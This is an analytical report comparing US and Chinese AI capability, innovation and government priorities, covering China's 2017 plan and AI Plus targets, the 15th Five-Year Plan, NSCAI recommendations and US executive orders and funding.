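# The US-China AI race: applied capability, innovation and government priorities

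## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and their competition extends to trade, research and military planning. A common view is that they are roughly matched in applied AI but that the United States leads in innovation. Applied AI means AI used in products, firms, public services and armed forces. Leading in innovation means that American laboratories are first with new methods and the most capable models, and others build on their work. In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country the world's main AI innovation centre by 2030. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Report* (2021), this would mean taking a position the United States has long held.

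### An influential version

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, scored the two countries against each other in 2018, but the most influential version of the claim in Washington came in March 2021. It was made by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics set up by Congress. In the opening letter of its *Final Report*, chair Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and vice chair Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". The letter does not list the applications, but Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) gives parts of payment technology and facial recognition as examples.

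The other half of the judgement is in NSCAI's strategy chapter, *Chapter 9*, which sets out what the United States would need to do "to retain its innovation leadership". The commissioners noted that the main indexes of AI development generally placed the United States ahead, but they thought the gap was closing quickly and that China had a reasonable chance of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation within the coming decade.

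This is looser than the judgement people usually take from it. "Many areas" can include research as well as products, so the commissioners did not quite say that China had caught up only in using AI. They seem to have had some trouble settling the wording. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) quotes a January draft in which China was "already an AI peer", without the qualification. The commissioners also had little reason to understate China's position, since their job was to look for ways to maintain an American technological advantage and they recommended $40 billion for federal AI research as a first instalment.

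In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, argued nearly the reverse of the usual judgement, that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. He compared China to the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. One comparison of countries across nine technical fields ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering innovations and worst at getting them adopted, and American officials who looked mainly at research spending and science doctorates badly overestimated it. For China, Ding pointed to slow uptake of industrial software and smart sensors, and to an international index of access to digital technology that ranked China 83rd, 67 places below the United States. Most of this evidence concerns older digital technology, so it is better treated as a basis for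 predicting how AI will spread in China than as a measure of how it has spread.

### Inventing, leading and spreading

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three things: inventing a method, having the most capable system at a given date, and getting a technology into wide use, which economists call diffusion. A chatbot shows how one can happen without the others.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, descend from the transformer, a design that Google researchers set out in a 2017 paper. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) calls that paper a landmark. The design came from an American company, but it relies on attention, a mechanism that researchers working mainly in Montreal introduced in 2014 for machine translation. The most capable chatbots are also American. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than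 any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Microsoft (2026) concluded from its figures for late 2025 that leadership in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself produce broad adoption. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United States 21st, with 31.3% of people aged 15 to 64 having used a generative AI product during the quarter. The United Arab Emirates, which has no company in Gul's three-way contest, ranked first with 70.1%. In the second quarter the American share rose to 33.0% but the rank did not change, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news portal's summary of Microsoft's next report.

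None of this means that China is ahead of the United States in chatbot use. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives 26.3% for the United States and 15.4% for China on the same measure for the first half of 2025, though I would not rely heavily on the Chinese figure.

Microsoft starts with activity on more than a billion Windows devices, then adjusts for the devices it cannot see. A country's figure therefore depends more on the adjustment when its people use Windows less to reach chatbots. The lead also depends on where users are counted. *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a Chinese commentary from 虎嗅网, ranks ByteDance's chatbot Doubao first within China, with 155 million weekly users, but puts OpenAI's ChatGPT far ahead worldwide.

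### How a model is made and run

A language model is essentially a huge collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares to dials. In training, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights hold much of what the model has learned. Developers usually then train the model further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers, so that it can hold a conversation or write a program.

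Running a finished model is separate from training it. The weights stay fixed, and the model computes its reply one token at a time. Both training and running a model use compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips, so a company short of compute has to choose between training its next model and serving users of its current one.

Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others and works out which connections matter, accounts for a good deal of the computation. A text of *n* tokens has about *n*² pairs, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI (月之暗面) released in July 2026, accepts a million tokens at once, or about a trillion pairs. Moonshot's engineers avoid most of that work by using Kimi Delta Attention, a mechanism that needs less computation, in three of every four attention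 layers. In *Kimi K3开放日*, the company reports that this and other new methods produced a 2.5-fold gain in what it gets from each unit of compute.

American developers generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, so customers can query the models but cannot download them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, with enough memory, run it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because a developer can publish the weights and disclose very little about the training data. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, complained to Krywko that people mix the two up.

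Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer puts many questions to the stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. Companies can do this with their own models without controversy, but using a competitor's is more contentious. In September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, alleged that six Chinese companies, among them Moonshot and its rival DeepSeek, had bought subscriptions to American models in bulk and trained on the outputs. Osmonbekov reported that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

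Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. The choice of tasks matters a great deal. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, and its British counterpart tested K3 on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. A model could score high on this benchmark and still be mediocre at legal drafting.

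CAISI also charts the best American and Chinese models over time, which lets readers express the gap in months. Suppose a Chinese model in December matches a score that an American model reached in May. The backward-looking lag is seven months. The forward-looking lag is how long Chinese developers will take to match the American score of December, which could be four months or fourteen, depending on chips, methods and how much they can learn from the leader. Commentators often quote the backward-looking lag as though it were the forward-looking one.

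### Why frontier capability sits in the middle

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. A company can get near the frontier without inventing much, by spending more compute on known methods or by distilling a stronger model. It can also invent new methods and still trail the best models, so test scores alone don't measure innovation. Moonshot's engineers devised new forms of attention, but the Kimi team conceded at launch that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance.

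The link to applied AI is just as loose. Better models make new uses possible, but many uses don't need the best model. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American ones. "Reasonably well" is a vague standard, and Kanitkar still gave American models the advantage on the most complex tasks. But if the figure is even roughly right, a country could trail at the frontier for years and lose little in most everyday engineering work. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek similarly found that its models lagged American ones in performance but were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models.

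A company can also build a capable model without having the means to deliver it to everyone who wants it. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the model's weights partly solves this problem. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, explained to Krywko that once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model on their own hardware. Moonshot loses some control over the model but reaches more users than it could have afforded to serve itself.

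So it makes sense to count frontier capability as part of innovation leadership, as in the common judgement, but to measure it separately from new methods and from use.

### The main developers

The list of American companies is short. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI began as AI companies, while Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are large technology companies that also build models.

China's list is longer and includes some unexpected developers. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei have their own model families, as do smaller firms such as MiniMax and StepFun. Even the food-delivery company Meituan has a model, LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul regards this spread as a strength, since one company's failure would not remove China from the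 competition, and suspects that no single Chinese firm will ever overtake the American leaders on every measure. Different firms may lead in different areas, as ByteDance has tried to do in video generation. That would make the race hard to judge by a single ranking.

### A short chronology

- July 2017: The State Council issues the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with its 2030 goal.
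- October 2022: The United States introduces its first broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step. American technology shares lose about $1 trillion in value.
- July 2026: Moonshot unveils Kimi K3 on the 17th and describes it as the world's largest open-weight system, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). The weights follow on the 27th, as Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, reported.
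- November 2026: The leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with Google's Gemini 4 also near the top.

The American models that Moonshot measured K3 against in July had successors by November, so any statement about the gap needs a date.

### What the evidence can measure

Planning documents record what a government intends and which results it tells officials to pursue. Controlled tests measure capability on chosen tasks, but give little evidence of who invented the methods or who uses the result. Surveys and usage records count the people and firms using AI, but seldom show what they gain from it. Counts of robots and driverless cars in service also measure use. Military records cover purchases and exercises much better than performance in combat. Papers and patents come closest to a record of invention, and citations give some idea of who builds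 on whose work. Figures for money, researchers and chips measure what each country puts in. Causal studies can estimate whether state support changed anything, usually for policies several years old. Forecasts record only what people expected, and become useful once the date has passed and someone can check them against what happened.

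## What China's plans say, and which targets have been met

China's 2030 goal comes from the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which covers topics from brain science to pensions. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who had helped translate the plan, compared it to a list for Santa, with many wishes and little on how to fulfil them beyond spending money. They thought some passages were there mainly to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. But they warned against dismissing the plan, because officials put real political capital into drafting such a document and considerable money into carrying it out.

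In assessing China's starting point, the State Council ranked the country second in the world in papers and patents and claimed a world lead in speech and image recognition. It conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. NSCAI's judgement four years later was similar.

### Three steps to 2030

Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the world's most advanced countries in AI technology and its use by 2020. The plan also set output targets for that year of more than 150 billion yuan for the core AI industry, roughly the business of making AI, and more than 1 trillion yuan for related industries that AI would help grow.

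China aimed to achieve "major breakthroughs in basic theories" by 2025, with some technologies and applications leading the world and AI as the main force behind industrial upgrading. It also planned to have the beginnings of AI law and a system for assessing AI's safety by then. The output targets for 2025 rose to 400 billion yuan for the core industry and 5 trillion yuan for related industries.

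China aims to reach world-leading levels in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, and to become the world's primary AI innovation centre. It also aims for its core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by then, and related industries 10 trillion.

The 2020 output target required much faster growth than the later ones. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) quoted a private estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for the industry in 2017, so meeting the 2020 target meant a tenfold increase in three years. After that, the later targets required growth of a little over 20% a year.

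The plan's technical aims have held up less well than its financial targets. For 2030, the State Council named brain-inspired intelligence, autonomous intelligence, hybrid intelligence (people and machines working together) and swarm intelligence (many simple agents solving a problem jointly). It did not list large language models. Google's transformer paper had appeared only weeks before the plan, and hardly anyone, in Beijing or elsewhere, foresaw what it would lead to.

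### "The" centre or "a" centre

The Chinese phrase for the 2030 goal is 世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "world main AI innovation centre". Chinese has no articles, so a translator has to choose between "the" and "a", and 主要 (*zhǔyào*) can mean "main", "major" or "primary".

English translations differ, even among Chinese state sources. The State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), the government's own English summary, has "a global innovation center". A day later, *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (Wang, 2017), on the state broadcaster's website, had "the world's premier" centre. Creemers and Triolo's team chose "the world's primary AI innovation center", which is close to the version most common in Washington, while Caixin wrote "a major center". *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024), from the state news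 agency Xinhua, uses both "a major global AI innovation center" and "the world's major AI innovation center".

The rest of the plan also leaves open whether 主要 means "major" or "main". Near the beginning, the plan uses it for "the world's major developed countries", which are a group, but the 2025 step uses it to call AI "the main driving force" of industrial upgrading, and there can be only one main force. The sentence that sets the goal also calls for world-leading theory, technology and applications. This favours the more ambitious reading, though the wording of the goal doesn't require China to be the sole leader.

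The wording affects whether China will have met the goal in 2030. China is arguably "a major centre" already, but it would have to overtake the United States to become "the primary centre".

### How a plan becomes a project

The State Council uses its plans mainly to tell other officials what to work on. The Ministry of Science and Technology drove the 2017 plan and gained an office to promote it. Creemers, Triolo and their co-authors saw this partly as an attempt by science officials to stay relevant while private companies did most of the work.

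Later in 2017 the ministry picked a "national team" of companies, each of which would build a platform in one field for others to use. It assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision. The team was not a very good guide to which companies would matter later, since DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist until 2023. From 2019 the ministry also approved pilot zones, beginning with Beijing, where cities could try out AI policies before others copied them.

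A more recent method is the open competition. In *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) posted a list of technical tasks and invited companies, universities and institutes to bid for them. Provincial departments and the large central state-owned groups then nominated projects, normally no more than 50 per province. The tasks are far more exact than anything in the 2017 plan. The guide for applicants, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), includes targets that an engineer could check, such as a chip for training large models that by 2027 reaches at least 90% of the speed of advanced foreign chips in half-precision (16-bit) arithmetic, and a computing cluster that starts answering a user within 200 milliseconds.

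For applications, the government relies on pilot bases, where companies test AI for a particular industry and turn what works into standards. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports more than 30 national bases. At one under construction in Jinan, the operator Inspur Yunzhou plans 20 demonstrations of AI in industrial software, an area where Jeffrey Ding thought Chinese firms were slow.

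Provinces and cities also write their own plans, and central planning tends to go wrong at this level. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without considering demand or local grid capacity. Central planners are now trying to regain control over where the data centres go.

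China steers capital to priority industries through state-backed investment funds called guidance funds, and now has a national one for venture capital. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management described subtler incentives to DigiChina. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Sun thinks the state makes following the plan the cheapest option, rather than ordering companies to build particular models or buy particular chips.

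### AI Plus and the 70% question

The AI Plus initiative is the State Council's main policy for spreading AI. The State Council issued it in August 2025 as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, an instruction to every province and ministry. It covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include AI phones, connected cars, robots and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

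The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) gives no denominator for the 70% figure. The Chinese text is also a little vaguer than the English, because it refers to the rate of use of smart devices, agents "and so on" (等), which leaves room for other applications. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, also found no guidance on how anyone would measure penetration.

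Commentators often read the target as a share of people. Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* treats it as 70% of the population, or nearly a billion users, and Geopolitechs similarly expects AI assistants and devices to become daily necessities for over 70% of people in China. By comparison, the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) reports about 250 million generative AI users at the end of 2024, or about 18% of the population.

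The target could also refer to devices. A note from CCID, a research institute under MIIT, describes new national standards that define AI devices, grade them and specify how to test them. Officials could use these standards to measure the share of phones or cars that reach a given grade. But a person can own an AI phone and never use the AI, and device standards don't help much with counting agents.

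Or it could mean industries, for which the official figures differ widely. At the start of December 2026, Xinhua reported that AI's overall penetration rate in China's key industries had passed 80%, citing the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. In March, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, had said that just over 30% of manufacturers with annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Some of the gap may reflect growth during 2026, but most of it is probably because the officials counted different things, since an industry can use AI somewhere even if most of its factories don't.

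So a Chinese official who wants to announce success in 2027 should have little trouble finding a rate above 70%. Outsiders can't use the target to judge how far AI has spread, but even a vague number with a close deadline gives thousands of local officials a reason to start AI projects.

Some government researchers are more cautious than the headline figures suggest. In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, attributed AI's slow spread in manufacturing mainly to strict demands for data and reliability, the variety of factories, and cost, rather than to the models themselves. If Yang is right, catching up with the best American models would do little for Chinese factories.

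### The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030

The current Five-Year Plan ends in the year the 2030 goal is due. AI is much more prominent in it than in the previous plan. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told DigiChina that it mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

EUCLERA's English translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* lists 20 main national indicators, none of which is for AI. The closest is the share of GDP that comes from core digital industries, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. Research spending should grow by more than 7% a year, and high-value patents should rise from 16 to more than 22 per 10,000 people. All three targets are "anticipatory", meaning that the government expects to meet them but does not bind itself to them. The targets for forest cover and grain capacity are binding.

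The plan's chapter on supply contains commitments to more computing power, better algorithms and more data, and includes feasibility studies for very large computing clusters. The next chapter, on use, incorporates AI Plus and its six fields. Ministries then fill in the details for each sector. Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) describes one such plan for the software industry, whose aims for 2028 include better coding tools.

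The plan also calls for "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields" of science and technology. "Co-leading" is more modest than the usual English version of the 2030 goal, and it suggests that planners would count a shared lead as a success.

The plan also devotes a chapter to making companies the main force in innovation. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read this as an admission by China's planners that companies are often poorly connected to the researchers whose breakthroughs they could sell. Those breakthroughs come from state universities and institutes much more often in China than in the United States. The previous plan had a single line on the subject, and Murphy thinks the expansion to a full chapter means Chinese leaders believe the problem is getting worse. Ding described much the same weakness.

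### Scoring the 2020 and 2025 targets

| Target in the 2017 plan | Latest official evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: core industry above 150 billion yuan | More than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 (Xinhua) | Passed, though a 2025 figure can't show whether it was on time |
| 2020: related industries above 1 trillion yuan | No comparable figure | Probably passed |
| 2020: technology and use in step with the most advanced countries | No official measure | A matter of judgement |
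| 2025: core industry above 400 billion yuan | More than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 (Xinhua) | Passed three times over |
| 2025: related industries above 5 trillion yuan | No comparable figure | Open |
| 2025: major breakthroughs in basic theory | No official measure | A matter of judgement |

By the official count, China's core AI industry has passed the 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan five years early. That count deserves some suspicion because it depends on what is included in the core industry.

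The 1.2 trillion yuan figure began as an estimate of the industry's expected size by a research institute under MIIT, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). In January a vice-minister still described the figure as expected, China Daily (2026) reported, but by March the minister was presenting it as the result. By then, a national industry conference had put the industry's size at "exceeding 1 trillion yuan", according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2026).

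CCID, another institute under the same ministry, put the 2025 revenue of the "AI core sector" at 4.77 trillion yuan, four times the other institute's figure, according to Ma (2026) in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*. The two institutes must have defined the industry very differently. CCID's report also uses the phrase "core industries for smart economy", which sounds broad enough to include a lot of hardware.

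Local figures are just as hard to reconcile. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) gives more than 550 billion yuan for the city, nearly half of the ministry's national total. Beijing is aiming for the same amount in 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). If both cities used the ministry's definition, there would be little left for Shenzhen, where Huawei and Tencent are based, or Hangzhou, home of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The cities probably use a broader definition. Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, plans for 1.2 trillion yuan of core AI revenue by 2030, according to GMT8 Press' *By 2030, the operating income of the core artificial intelligence industry* (2026). That exceeds the State Council's target for the whole country.

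The ministry's AI figure comes without an explanation of whether "scale" means total revenue or value added. Suppose a company sells a chip for 100 yuan to a server maker, which sells the server for 150 to a cloud company, which earns 200 by renting it out. Their revenue adds up to 450 yuan, but value added, which subtracts what each company bought from the others, is at most 200. The National Bureau of Statistics uses value added for digital industries as a whole, and its *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) puts them at 14.1 trillion yuan in 2024.

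It is fairly safe to say that China met its 2025 target for the core industry, because the ministry could exclude two-thirds of what it counts and still reach 400 billion yuan. It is much less safe to say that China has already met the 2030 target, since excluding just over a sixth would bring the total below 1 trillion yuan.

Passing an output target is also very weak evidence of innovation. Sales of face-recognition cameras that run on a ten-year-old method add as much to the total as equal sales of something new. Passing the target doesn't show that the plan caused the growth, either. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues expected private companies to put China among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, perhaps without much help from any government plan.

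The theoretical aims are closer to what people mean by innovation, but nobody can properly judge whether they have been met, because the State Council didn't say what would count as a major breakthrough or who would decide. Moonshot's new forms of attention are real inventions, but they improve on a mechanism that others devised. Whether they count as a breakthrough in basic theory or as very good engineering depends on how strict the standard is. The other half of the 2025 aim, that "some technologies and applications" would lead the world, is so easy to satisfy that China had arguably done it in speech and image recognition before the plan began.

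### General intelligence or diffusion

American laboratories often say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Analysts disagree about whether the Chinese government also wants AGI or mainly wants to spread the use of existing AI.

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, traces the government's interest in AGI to a passage in the 2017 plan on "general artificial intelligence" models and theory. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that scientists should explore AI's uncharted frontiers. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI. The city promised in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai started its own AGI programme in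 April 2025. Johnson reads AI Plus as the point at which AGI became part of national planning. He doesn't deny that Beijing wants diffusion, but argues that wide use pays for frontier research and makes it politically popular, so the government doesn't need to choose between diffusion and AGI.

Johnson's evidence from local governments is solid, but his reading of AI Plus is weaker. He infers an interest in AGI from the State Council's interest in agents and large scientific models, but a government can want both without wanting AGI. He also writes that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not name AGI, which is hard to reconcile with the passage he quotes from the 2017 plan.

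The Five-Year Plan, published five months later, gave his side stronger support. Its chapter on algorithms calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", and a separate list of frontier science projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

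Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same plan in a piece for DigiChina. She called the official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse". The Five-Year Plan has only the one modest phrase about pathways, and the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year, doesn't mention AGI. Costigan took this to mean that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but won't stake the country's future on it. She pointed out that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, means "general-purpose AI" and doesn't suggest a humanlike mind, as "AGI" does in the US.

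The point about translation doesn't prove much, since Chinese researchers who do want humanlike machines use the same term. Her point about emphasis is better. The AI Plus targets with dates and percentages are for the use of AI. For general AI, the plan mentions only "exploring" and sets no deadline. In late 2026, the planning agency named mining, work at heights and disaster response as its priorities for AI Plus projects.

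Even Zhu Songchun, the head of Beijing's institute for general AI, now promotes AI Plus in these terms. In People's Daily's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026), Zhu illustrates it with an assistant that answers residents' requests in Chongqing, a system that runs an asphalt plant and a weather-warning service for developing countries. This was publicity for a general audience, so it is weak evidence of what the institute works on, but it does show that the Party's newspaper wants the public to see AI's practical uses.

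The documents suggest that China has a research interest in AGI and a much larger, more urgent programme to spread the use of AI. They don't suggest a national crash programme to reach AGI first, although a government that had one might not publish it. How China divides its scarce computing power between training giant models and running AI for factories would be better evidence of its priorities than the documents' wording. The Five-Year Plan's section on computing calls for more capacity of every kind but doesn't specify how to divide it between those uses.

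## What the United States has prioritised, and how it responded to China's goal

The United States has never had an equivalent of China's 2017 plan, which set dates and output targets. American strategy is spread across executive orders, a commission's report and one large statute. Little of it comes with new funding, because a president can direct how agencies use their existing money, but only Congress can give them more.

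### From the 2019 order to the CHIPS Act

Donald Trump launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019, nineteen months after China's plan. The Trump administration's order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), starts from the premise that the United States already leads the world in AI research and deployment. Agencies that fund research had to make AI a priority and budget for it, but they could decide what amount was "appropriate for this prioritization". They also had to open more federal data to AI researchers and give AI work priority on government supercomputers. The order gave officials 120 days to write a plan, possibly classified, to protect the American lead from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". It does not name China or mention the 2030 goal.

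The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was blunter two years later, when its chair and vice chair wrote that they took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States "within a decade". The commission cited that ambition to argue for heavy public spending. It wanted perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, because a single plant 110 miles across the water from China made most of the world's cutting-edge chips. For AI research outside defence, it proposed $2 billion in fiscal 2022, doubling every year to reach $32 billion in fiscal 2026.

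The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion to build and expand chip factories in the United States and about $11 billion for semiconductor research. It also created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip-making. Companies that took the grants had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. The law deals with China mainly through this restriction, and it sets no AI target comparable to the State Council's.

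The "science" half of the act did less well. It authorised large increases for research agencies, but Congress has to appropriate the money separately. For fiscal 2024, the act authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university computer science, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

### The $32 billion proposal and actual spending

Stanford HAI's *AI Index* puts federal spending on AI research outside defence at about $1.7 billion in fiscal 2022 and $1.8 billion in fiscal 2023. The commission had recommended $4 billion for 2023. The request for 2024 was about $1.9 billion. Even if spending had doubled every year after 2023, it would have reached only $14.4 billion in 2026. Reaching $32 billion that year would have required almost an eighteenfold increase from 2023, and no later federal initiative provided money on that scale.

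These totals are imprecise because agencies largely decide for themselves which projects count as AI. A grant for medical imaging, for example, might or might not be counted. The 2019 order doesn't resolve this, since it defines AI circularly as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI". The totals also exclude defence, for which the commission made a separate proposal. Still, the target would have been within reach only if the agencies had failed to count more than nine-tenths of their AI research.

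The commission got the factories it had asked for but not the research budget. This is probably partly because American companies were already paying for frontier models by 2023, which made a large public programme look less urgent. But the commissioners had wanted public money because they worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the largest breakthroughs. Private spending may have kept the United States ahead, but it did not address that concern.

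### From leadership to dominance

In January 2025, days into his second term, Trump told agencies to find and undo Biden administration measures that hindered AI development. The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), also raised the stated aim from leadership to "global AI dominance" and called for an action plan.

The White House published that plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. It lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies, such as speeding up permits for data centres, encouraging open-weight models and enforcing chip export controls more strictly. It also calls for CAISI to check whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, and for diplomats to counter Chinese influence in standards bodies. The plan appropriates no money. China is plainly the rival in the plan, but its argument isn't based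 on China's 2030 goal.

Several orders filled in parts of this agenda:

- July 2025: The Commerce Department was to help companies sell complete packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. The text is in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025).
- November 2025: Trump started the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The order, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance".
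- December 2025: The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) justifies this partly by the need for American leadership.

Security took up more of the agenda in 2026. In June, Trump ordered agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of military, intelligence and civilian federal systems. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents this as a way for the United States to remain the leader in AI innovation. The order's policy statement, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also promises to protect American intellectual property from theft by "adversaries", without naming any.

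On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised it as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The same day, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

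Of these documents, only the commission's report makes China's timetable central to its argument. The later ones take the rivalry for granted and leave some basic questions open. After Moonshot and Alibaba released strong new models in July 2026, officials had still not decided how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, or how to get other countries to adopt American AI, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," said Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

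### The two governments' instruments

| Instrument | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Dated targets for output and use, including 70% penetration by 2027 | Leadership or "dominance", with no date or measure |
| Funding | Guidance funds, local subsidies, open competitions for listed tasks | Grants and tax credits for chip factories, modest research grants |
| Procurement | Proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products | Instruction to buy language models free of "ideological bias" |
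| Regulation | Providers of public chatbots register them with the internet regulator | Voluntary accord with six companies, federal challenges to state AI laws |
| Export policy | Open-weight models and AI partnerships, mainly with developing countries | Limits on chip sales to China, promotion of American AI packages elsewhere |

The United States and China both combine state direction with private enterprise. Washington has paid for factories and decides which chips its companies may sell to China, while Beijing leaves most frontier models to private firms. The clearest difference is that Chinese officials can at least claim to have met their targets, while the United States is pursuing dominance, which has no clear endpoint.

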